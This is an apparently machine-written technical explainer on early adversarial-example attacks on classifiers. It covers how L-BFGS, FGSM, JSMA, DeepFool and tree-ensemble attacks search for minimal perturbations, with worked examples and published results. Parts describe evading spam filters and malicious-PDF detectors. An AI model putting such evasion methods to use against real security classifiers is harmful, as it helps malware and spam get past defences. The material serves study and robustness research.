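# How early attacks on classifiers formulated the search for adversarial examples: L-BFGS, FGSM, JSMA, and attacks on support vector machines and tree ensembles

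## What is an adversarial example, and how is the search for one written as an optimisation problem?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a picture of handwriting, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network, then labelled them as ostriches. Security researchers were studying the same problem under the name "evasion".

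In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they later put online, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, using 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with grey levels from 0 to 255. They then altered a 3 that the classifier had labelled correctly. Each step of the attack changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, and the whole attack could change it by at most 5,000, about 2.5 per cent of the change needed to turn an entirely black image white. The final image looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier labelled it as one.

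Finding such an image is an optimisation problem in which the attacker searches the possible changes to the input for the one that scores best on some measure. The attacks published between 2013 and 2017 differ in that measure, in how they define a small change, and in the kind of model they work on.

### How a model turns features into a label

The numbers that describe an input are its features. For an image they are usually the pixel intensities, which Biggio and colleagues divided by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1. An attack adds a perturbation r to the original input x, and the result, x + r, must also be a valid input. Attacks on images therefore require every feature of x + r to stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. Other kinds of data have different constraints. In their experiments on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add keywords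 but not remove them, because removing an object can corrupt the file.

Most classifiers compute a numerical score before they pick a label. With two classes, one score g(x) is enough, and its sign gives the label. A neural network with more classes computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the network picks the first class.

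A loss measures how wrong the output is for a given label. The most common one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. In the example, it is 0.42 for the first class and 1.42 for the second. An attacker can try to raise the loss for the correct label or lower it for a chosen wrong label. Many attacks do this with the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss or score changes as each feature increases. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

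In a neural network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The last layer produces the logits. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs after rounding each to 0 or 1. Its output was 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The correct answer was 0 in both cases, because 0.37 and 0.43 both round to 0.

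A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the score g(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. Training chooses the weights to leave a wide margin between the two classes. A kernel SVM instead computes a weighted sum of the input's similarities to stored training examples, with positive weights for examples of one class and negative weights for the other. The common RBF kernel measures similarity as exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

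*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes a decision tree as a chain of if-else tests. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the label. A random forest grows many trees on random samples of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to reduce the remaining error, and adds up their outputs. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) treats both as one kind of model, in which every tree contributes the number at its active leaf and the sign of the sum gives the label. If three trees contribute 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.5 and the label is positive. The score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based attacks cannot use it.

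### Four ways to measure a change

Papers on adversarial examples mostly use four distances. The L0 distance counts the features that changed. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes, the L2 distance is the straight-line length of the perturbation, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any feature.

If a four-pixel image changes from (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0), the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two pixels change, the absolute changes add up to 0.7, the length of the perturbation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the largest absolute change is 0.4. The table compares this perturbation with one that moves every pixel by 0.2.

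| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first perturbation is smaller under L0 and L1, and the second is smaller under L2 and L-infinity, so "the smallest change that fools the classifier" is defined only once a distance is chosen. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, minimising L0 tends to produce a few changes of any size, while minimising L-infinity tends to produce many small changes spread evenly. They also note that the choice matters less when features can only be 0 or 1, because L1 and L2 then rank perturbations in the same order as L0, and the L-infinity distance of any change is 1.

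Readers can also misjudge a distance if they overlook its units. The limit of 5,000 grey levels in the example of the 3 and the 7 is an L1 distance of 19.6 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues report the root-mean-square change per pixel. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so multiplying this figure by 28, the square root of 784, gives the L2 distance. Their average of 0.058 for one small network is an L2 distance of about 1.6.

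### Three forms of the problem

The minimum-distance form looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise d(x, x + r), subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x) and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here d is whichever distance the attacker has chosen. The budget form fixes the distance in advance and does as much damage as possible within it:

minimise g(x + r), subject to d(x, x + r) ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

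This version assumes two classes and an input whose score starts out positive. With more classes, the attacker maximises the loss for the correct label instead. The penalty form drops the hard condition on the label and adds the distance and a loss together, with a weight c that sets how much the distance counts:

minimise c · d(x, x + r) + loss(x + r, t), subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

where t is the label that the attacker wants.

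A model with a single feature shows how the three relate. Let the score be g(x) = 10x − 6, and start from x = 0.8, where the score is 2 and the label is positive. The score reaches zero at x = 0.6, so the solution to the minimum-distance problem is to decrease x by 0.2, or slightly more. In the budget form with ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower x only to 0.7, where the score is 1 and the label is unchanged. With ε = 0.3, she can lower x to 0.5, where the score is −1, which is further than she needs to go to change the label.

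The penalty form here uses the squared change as the distance and the cross-entropy for the negative label, ln(1 + e^g), as the loss. With c = 25, the best change is about −0.13, and the label does not flip. With c = 5, it is about −0.29, which goes further past the boundary than necessary. With c = 12.5, it lands exactly on the boundary. An attack that uses the penalty form therefore has to try many values of c and keep the smallest change that flips the label.

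The minimum-distance and budget forms would agree if both were solved exactly, because solving the budget problem for larger and larger budgets would show the label flipping just as the budget passed the minimum distance. Szegedy and colleagues note that the penalty form gives the exact answer when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but that the loss of a neural network generally is not. They used it anyway because the original problem is hard to solve directly. The loss changes smoothly, so a search can follow its gradient, which is not possible with a label that jumps from one value to another.

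Biggio and colleagues chose the budget form, which pushes the score as far down as the limit allows. They argue that an input with the smallest possible change only just crosses the boundary, so it fails if the defender shifts the threshold slightly. Results in this form are error rates at a fixed budget. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) let every pixel move by up to 0.25, and the error of a logistic regression model (another linear classifier) on 3s and 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The minimum-distance form gives a separate distance for each input, which makes it easier to see how much two models differ in robustness. Later work often combines the two forms. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) states the usual problem as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label, within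 a budget.

Each form has a targeted and an untargeted version. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong label t, so the condition becomes label(x + r) = t. With two classes, the two versions are the same. With ten digits, there are nine possible targets, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, observe that an untargeted attack amounts to trying every target and keeping the closest result. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore never larger than the smallest targeted one, so comparing the two directly would be unfair. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

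The table lists the main attacks of the period by form.

| Attack | Source | Models | Form | Distance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-descent evasion | Biggio and colleagues | SVMs, neural networks | budget | L1 in the experiments | two classes |
| L-BFGS | Szegedy and colleagues | neural networks | minimum-distance, solved through the penalty form | L2 | targeted |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | Goodfellow and colleagues | neural networks, logistic regression | budget | L-infinity | untargeted |
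| Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) | Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | neural networks | minimum-distance, solved step by step up to a cap | L0 | targeted |
| Mixed-integer linear program (MILP) | Kantchelian and colleagues | tree ensembles | minimum-distance, exact | all four | two classes |
| Coordinate descent | Kantchelian and colleagues | tree ensembles | minimum-distance, approximate | L0 | two classes |
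| Step along the weight vector | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | linear SVMs | budget, spent in one step | L2 | untargeted |
| Search for a nearby leaf | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | decision trees | looks for a label change without minimising the distance | none | untargeted |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini and Wagner | neural networks | penalty | L0, L2, L-infinity | targeted |

### Origins in spam filtering

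The minimum-distance form predates the work on images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who edits messages to get past it. The filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores. A message counts as spam if its total exceeds a threshold. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer wants the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score down to the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called the result the "minimum cost camouflage" and wrote the search for it as an integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables.

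Suppose a message's total is 3.0 above the threshold, and the spammer can add any of three words, which lower the total by 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5 and have 12, 4 and 5 letters. If she wants to add as few words as possible, any two of them will do. If she wants to add as few letters as possible, she should choose the second and third words, which lower the total by 3.1 and have nine letters between them. Dalvi and colleagues tested both ways of measuring the change, and a third setting in which the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

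On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before any tampering. It missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, 477 when her additions were counted by the letter, and 408 when she was limited to synonyms. The spammer knew everything about the filter, so this was a white-box attack.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. She starts from the email that would sell best. The cost of any other version is its weighted L1 distance from that email, which is the sum of the absolute differences in their features, each multiplied by a weight. Removing the product's name would add more to this cost than removing most other words.

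In both papers, distance represented what the attacker gives up, in effort or lost sales. In the work on images, it came to represent how much of the change a person would notice, which is a much less precise idea. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they decline to say which is best.

### Failed attacks and exact minima

Lowd and Meek could also check how close their attack came to the optimum, because the smallest change that gets a message past a linear filter is easy to compute. They trained two such filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Over half the time, the attack's changes were at most 17 per cent larger than the true minimum, and in the worst case they were 50 per cent larger. These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not start because it found no single word that affected the filter's decision. That happened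 in 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer would get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails.

For most other models, nobody knows the true minimum distance, and an attack gives only an upper bound on it. If an attack finds an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 1.5, the minimum is 1.5 or less. If it finds nothing, it gives no bound, because there may be no adversarial example nearby or the attack may have missed one.

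Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem in their PDF experiments, where neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than SVMs. They attributed this to the network's score being nearly flat far from the boundary. The score is the output g of a sigmoid function, whose slope is proportional to g(1 − g). That product is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. A step then hardly changes the score, and the attack stops. When they added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, many more of the malicious files evaded the networks.

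Defensive distillation, a way of training neural networks to resist attack, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, which showed that the low success rate reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

Kantchelian and colleagues used an exact solver to attack tree ensembles. It finds an adversarial example and rules out any closer to the original input, so it gives the minimum distance, up to a small numerical tolerance. They proved that no fast method can exist for all tree ensembles unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, but the solver worked on the ordinary boosted trees and random forests in their tests. For a set of boosted trees trained to resist attack, the search was still running after a day, so they reported the smallest perturbation the solver had found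 in an hour. The size of that perturbation is only an upper bound on the minimum distance, so the hardened trees may be easier to fool than it suggests.

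## How does the choice of distance change the best perturbation?

For a linear score, a short formula gives the minimum distance exactly, so the attacker needs no solver. Let the score be g(x) = w·x + b, and suppose it is positive. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, the sum of each feature's weight times its change. The attacker wants the smallest r for which w·r = −g(x), which brings the score to zero. The label changes just past that point, so a practical attack goes slightly further. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack on neural networks that builds on this formula, lengthens the final perturbation by 2 per cent.

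### The smallest perturbation of a linear score

Under L-infinity, every feature may change by up to e. Changing feature i by e against the sign of its weight lowers the score by e·|wᵢ|, the most that feature can contribute. Changing one feature doesn't limit how much the others can change, so the attacker changes them all. This lowers the score by e times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of w. The smallest e that brings the score to zero is g(x) divided by that norm.

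The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. Changing feature i by one unit can lower the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker changes only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|. The minimum distance is g(x) divided by that |wᵢ|.

Squared L2 distance grows with the square of the change to each feature, so the first small change to a feature adds little and further changes of the same size add more. The best perturbation therefore changes each feature in proportion to its weight. It meets the boundary at a right angle, and its length is g(x) divided by the L2 norm of w.

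In all three cases, the minimum distance is |g(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) in effect defines this norm as the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the formula for every Lp distance with p between 1 and infinity. The Lp distance is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. Its dual is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

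*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a related formula for the perturbation itself, which it credits to Melachrinoudis (1997). Each feature changes in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, by an amount proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. For L-infinity, q is 1, so the exponent is 0 and all features change by the same amount. For L2, the exponent is 1, so the changes are proportional to the weights. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole change goes to the feature with the largest |wᵢ|.

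Take w = (4, 2, −1), b = −1 and x = (0.9, 0.6, 0.3). The score is 3.6 + 1.2 − 0.3 − 1 = 3.5.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Minimum distance | Best perturbation | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3.5 / 7 = 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5, +0.5) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.8) |
| L2 | √21 ≈ 4.58 | 3.5 / 4.58 ≈ 0.764 | −w/6 ≈ (−0.667, −0.333, +0.167) | (0.233, 0.267, 0.467) |
| L1 | 4 | 3.5 / 4 = 0.875 | (−0.875, 0, 0) | (0.025, 0.6, 0.3) |

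All three new inputs lie on the boundary. The first has a score of 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 1 = 0, the second 0.933 + 0.533 − 0.467 − 1 = 0, up to rounding, and the third 0.1 + 1.2 − 0.3 − 1 = 0. Each perturbation is the smallest of the three only under the distance it minimises:

| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for L-infinity | 1.5 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| Best for L2 | 1.167 | 0.764 | 0.667 |
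| Best for L1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

L0 has no dual norm because it is not a true norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the number of changed features the same. If features could take any value, changing any one with a nonzero weight would be enough, so the problem is meaningful only because features must stay between 0 and 1. Within that range, the first feature can fall by 0.9 and lower the score by 3.6, the second can fall by 0.6 and lower it by 1.2, and the third can rise by 0.7 and lower it by 0.7. The attacker changes the features that can lower the score most first, until the total reaches 3.5, and here the first feature is enough. The order depends on how far each feature can move as well as on its weight. A feature with weight 4 at 0.1 can lower the score by only 0.4, while a feature with weight 2 at 0.9 can lower it by 1.8.

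The range can also rule out the changes given by the other formulas. If b were −0.5, the score would be 4 and the L1 formula would lower the first feature by 1, but that feature can fall by only 0.9. The attacker would lower it by 0.9 and the second feature by 0.2, for a total change of 1.1.

With more than two classes, the attacker can treat each wrong label as a two-class problem, in which the score is the correct label's logit minus the wrong label's. She then picks the closest label, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do. Which label is closest can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose two wrong labels both have logits 2 below the correct label's, and the differences in weights are (3, 0, 0) for the first and (2, 2, 2) for the second. The first label is closer under L1, at 0.67 against 1, but the second is closer under L-infinity, at 0.33 against 0.67.

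### Growth with the number of features

Suppose a linear model has n features and each weight has size m. A perturbation of size e can change the score by e·m·n under L-infinity, by e·m·√n under L2 and by e·m under L1. Goodfellow and colleagues used the L-infinity case to explain why imperceptible changes can fool a classifier. Many digital images store only 256 levels per value, so the format cannot record a change of less than one level, but a linear model still adds up such changes across all its features.

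A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, three per pixel. If each weight has magnitude 0.01, moving every feature by 1/255 in the worst direction changes the score by about 5.9. Moving every feature by the same amount in random directions typically changes it by only about 0.015, because most of the effects cancel. The ratio between the two changes is the square root of the number of features, about 388.

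Franceschi and colleagues measured how large random noise must be before 1.5 per cent of the noisy versions of an image get a different label. In their theory, for linear classifiers with randomly oriented weights, this noise is about √n times the minimum distance for every Lp distance with p above 1. The estimate roughly matched their measurements on VGG-19, a deep network that classifies photographs. Most photographs kept their label even after their pixel values were rounded to 3 bits, a visible change far larger than the adversarial one.

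The same value of e permits very different changes under the three distances, so the three growth rates do not mean that L-infinity attacks are inherently stronger. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 features by 1/255 has an L2 length of about 1.5 and an L1 length of about 590. With those lengths as their limits, the L2 and L1 attacks also change the score by about 5.9. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) therefore multiplies the L-infinity limit by n^(1/p) to set the limit for another Lp distance.

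Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct the claim that the effect grows in proportion to n, which holds only if the typical weight stays the same size as features are added. Neural networks usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the scores from growing with the number of inputs. The effect of an L-infinity perturbation then grows as √n, so an image with four times as many pixels is twice as sensitive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on small photographs enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The L1 norm of the gradient grew as √n in the trained networks too. Training on attacked images weakened this growth, and strong enough training removed it, but by then the networks had begun to lose accuracy.

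Copied pixels add no detail, so the experiment that used them is weak evidence about real high-resolution images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, started with large images and shrank them to sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. They recorded the mean squared change per feature at which an attack fooled a network on 90 per cent of images. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, depending on the dataset.

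The larger images have 39 times as many features, so growth proportional to √n would predict a 39-fold fall. In networks without defences, the fall ranged from 6.5-fold to 28-fold on photographs of food, and from 8-fold to 130-fold when the task was to tell which AI generator had made an image. The √n rule correctly predicts the direction of the change, but it is a poor guide to its size for a particular network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

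A small perturbation can also change the correct label, in which case the model makes no mistake by changing its answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) studies a linear model on a task whose correct labels come from a true linear score, and counts only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. Under L2, the attacker can then use only the part of w at right angles to the true weights. If the true weights in the example were (4, 2, 0), that part would be (0, 0, −1), and the minimum distance would rise from 0.764 to 3.5. No valid input is that far away in the third feature. But with randomly generated data and model weights, the probability that a label-preserving attack of fixed L2 size exists approaches 1 as features are added, unless the model's weights line up perfectly with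 the true ones.

The distance to a linear model's boundary depends on how the weights are spread across features, as well as on the length of the weight vector. The weights (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both have an L2 norm of 3, so an input with a score of 3 is at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary in either model. The L1 distance is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second, while the L-infinity distance is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Kantchelian and colleagues found that a linear model was easier to fool when its training penalised the L1 norm of the weights instead of the L2 norm. They attribute this to the few large weights that an L1 penalty produces. Such weights explain why the model is vulnerable to L0 and L1 changes, but under L-infinity, concentrated weights are an advantage if the L2 norm stays the same. Vilucchio and colleagues recommend penalising the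 weights with the dual of the norm used to measure the expected attack, which for L-infinity is the L1 norm.

### Attacks that treat a network as linear

A neural network's score is not linear, but an attack can approximate it near the current input by a linear function, with the gradient in place of w. The best perturbations then follow the same pattern as in the three-feature example. Under an L-infinity limit, the attack steps along the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. Under an L2 limit, it steps along the gradient itself, and under an L1 or L0 limit, it changes the one feature with the most effect. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, a small attack of size e raises the loss by about e times the dual norm of the loss gradient. In their tests, with L-infinity changes of 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, the average gradient norm predicted almost exactly how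 often an attack succeeded.

The example also suggests that an attack will look inefficient under a distance it was not built for. The sign step in the example has an L2 length of 0.866, 13 per cent above the minimum. With many weights drawn from a normal distribution, the excess is about 25 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report much larger gaps, with the sign method's perturbations averaging 5 times the length of DeepFool's for a small network on handwritten digits and about 25 times for GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs.

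Much of that gap may come from how the attacks were compared. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both in L2, which DeepFool minimises and the sign method does not. They also used one step size per dataset for the sign method, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of images, so it changed most images more than necessary.

### Where the linear approximation breaks down

When the score is curved, the linear formula predicts the wrong distance to the boundary. For example, the one-feature score g(x) = x² − 0.16 has a value of 0.65 and a slope of 1.8 at x = 0.9. The formula predicts a distance of 0.65/1.8 ≈ 0.36, but the boundary is at x = 0.4, a distance of 0.5. DeepFool corrects for this by recomputing the gradient after each step, which moves x to 0.539, then 0.418, then 0.4004. It then lengthens the total change by 2 per cent to cross the boundary. With many features, the direction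 can be wrong too, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation. A single sign step cannot correct its direction, and on some datasets the researchers could not fool the network on every image with one, however large they made it.

The decision boundary often curves only mildly close to an image. Franceschi and colleagues plotted cross-sections of a deep network's boundary near photographs, along random directions, and found them almost flat. This supports the linear approximation for small perturbations, though an attack does not move in a random direction.

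Saturation, the flattening of a sigmoid's output that stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack on neural networks, causes a different error. Passing the example's score of 3.5 through a sigmoid gives an output of 0.971, and the slope with respect to the score is only 0.028. An attacker who linearises this output and aims for an output of 0.5 gets an L-infinity distance of 2.36 instead of 0.5. The signs of the gradient are still correct, so a sign step of 0.5 would work. At a score of 20, however, the output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the computed gradient can be zero, which leaves the attack without a direction. Using the score before the sigmoid avoids the problem in this example.

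A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the linear formula divides by zero and gives an infinite distance to the boundary, even when the boundary is close. For example, if a tree's score is 1 when a feature exceeds 0.62 and −1 otherwise, lowering the feature from 0.63 to 0.62 changes the label. The minimum distance depends on where the thresholds are and which combinations of leaves they separate, so an attack on trees has to search those directly.

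## How did the L-BFGS attack look for the smallest L2 change?

For a linear model, a formula gives the closest point on the decision boundary. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the attacker has to search for that point. Szegedy and colleagues searched with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that gave the attack its name. For an image x with m pixel values and a target label l, they wanted to

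minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 length of the perturbation, f gives the network's label, and [0, 1]^m is the set of valid images. This is the minimum-distance form, and they approached it through the penalty form, with several values of c:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The original definition of the attack did not specify the loss. Tabacof and Valle chose cross-entropy when they rebuilt the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). Later descriptions often square the length of r, the change to the image. Examples are Carlini and Wagner's summary and the code of *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for testing models. The squared length is smooth everywhere, whereas the plain length has a sharp point at r = 0, where the image is unchanged.

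### How L-BFGS finds a minimum

A gradient gives the direction of a step but not its length. Newton's method sets the length by dividing the slope by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. With many features, the curvature is a matrix with an entry for every pair of features. Tabacof and Valle attacked OverFeat, a photograph classifier with 146,523 input values. Its matrix would have about 21 billion entries.

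L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) is a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature from how much the gradient changed over recent steps, without building the matrix of second derivatives. Tabacof and Valle stored the change in the input and the change in the gradient for each of 15 steps, which is about 4.4 million numbers for OverFeat.

For example, suppose a model has one feature and predicts the target label once r exceeds 1, and the cross-entropy for that label is ln(1 + e^(1−r)). With the squared distance and c = 0.25, the attacker minimises 0.25r² + ln(1 + e^(1−r)). The slope is −0.731 at r = 0 and −0.372 at r = 0.5. It rises by 0.359 over a distance of 0.5, so the curvature is about 0.72. Dividing the remaining slope of 0.372 by 0.72 gives a step of 0.52, which takes r to 1.02. Another such step takes r to 1.000, and the true minimum is at 1.

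The original L-BFGS algorithm has no way to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Byrd, Lu and colleagues (1995), in *A limited memory algorithm for bound constrained optimization*, added upper and lower limits in a version called L-BFGS-B. According to the documentation of lbfgsb, a Python implementation, the algorithm first moves the input straight down the gradient and fixes each feature when it reaches a limit. If two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.4 and rise at the same rate, the first stops at 1 when the second reaches 0.5, and only the second continues. The algorithm follows this path to the first minimum of its curved approximation, then uses the curvature estimate to improve the features it hasn't fixed.

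### The search over c

L-BFGS solves the problem for one value of c, so an outer search has to find the right value. In the one-feature example, the total is c·r² + ln(1 + e^(1−r)), which is smallest where 2cr = 1/(1 + e^(r−1)).

| c | Best r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | fails |
| 0.25 | 1 | lands on the boundary |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | succeeds but overshoots |

A larger c penalizes distance more heavily and so gives a smaller perturbation. The smallest successful perturbation therefore comes from the largest c that still works, which in the example is just below 0.25. Szegedy and colleagues, however, write that they looked for the "minimum c > 0" at which the attack succeeds. Taken literally, no such minimum exists in the example, because every smaller c also succeeds, with an ever larger perturbation (3.57 at c = 0.01). The small perturbations they report suggest that they searched in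 the right direction but described it incorrectly.

The same mistake appears in a 2019 survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, which also multiplies the distance by c and recommends increasing c until the attack succeeds. In the example, a search that began at c = 1 would never succeed, and one that began at 0.1 would stop immediately at 1.68.

In their own attack, Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the loss instead and minimise the distance plus c times the loss. This reverses the direction, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works. Tabacof and Valle do the same. They start from a tiny weight and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between a weight that fails and one that works. Starting from 1.5, this search would go as follows in the example:

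| Weight on the loss | Best r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.47 | fails |
| 3 | 0.82 | fails |
| 6 | 1.29 | succeeds |
| 4.5 | 1.08 | succeeds |
| 3.75 | 0.96 | fails |
| 4.125 | 1.02 | succeeds |

The exact answer is a weight of 4, equivalent to c = 0.25 on the distance. To save time, Tabacof and Valle start each run of L-BFGS-B from the perturbation the previous run found.

On a real network, the smallest weight that works does not always give the closest example. Carlini and Wagner tested this rule on MNIST with a different loss. For 70 per cent of images, the perturbation was within 5 per cent of the smallest that any weight gave, and for 98 per cent it was within 30 per cent. *Foolbox* also offers an attack that avoids the outer search by using SLSQP, a solver that can minimise the distance alone, subject to a condition on the loss.

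### Why convexity matters

If the solver finds the true minimum for some c, no shorter perturbation can have an equally low loss, because its total would be lower. Each solution is therefore the shortest perturbation for its level of loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln 2, about 0.69, everywhere on the boundary, so the attacker needs the solution with that loss. If the loss is convex, a local search cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum, and the solution moves smoothly as c changes, so some value of c puts it exactly on the boundary.

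Without convexity, the solution can jump past the boundary as c varies, even if the solver is perfect. Suppose an attacker can make no change, with a loss of 2, a change of length 1, with a loss of 0.69, or a change of length 1.2, with a loss of 0.05. She minimizes c times the squared length plus the loss. At c = 1.4, the totals are 2, 2.09 and 2.07, so she changes nothing. At c = 1.3, they are 2, 1.99 and 1.92, so she makes the longest change. No value of c makes her choose the change of length 1, although it is the shortest that reaches the boundary.

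With cross-entropy and more than two classes, the penalty form is not quite exact even when the loss is convex, although Szegedy and colleagues say that it is. Suppose the target's logit is 1 below the original label's and 0.5 above a third label's. Raising the first feature by 1 closes the gap to the original label, while raising the second feature only widens the target's lead over the third label. The shortest change that reaches the target's boundary is therefore (1, 0). But cross-entropy also falls when the third label becomes less likely, so the penalty form raises both features and reaches the boundary at about (1, 0.40), which is 8 per cent longer. It misses the shortest change because the loss, though convex, varies along the boundary.

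Choosing a target label makes the problem easier. Tabacof and Valle show that the untargeted problem is not convex even for a linear model, because the inputs with the original label form a convex region and the attacker has to find the nearest point outside it. With a target label, the attacker of a linear model searches inside a convex region instead, and could solve the untargeted problem by trying every label in turn. Tabacof and Valle considered this too slow for ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 labels, so they picked targets at random.

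### The distances it found

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six models trained on MNIST and measured the average change needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Three were linear models with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers, and the sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The last column of the table shows their root-mean-square figures multiplied by 28.

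| Model | Test error | Root-mean-square change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, 100 units per hidden layer | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Network, 200 units per hidden layer | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

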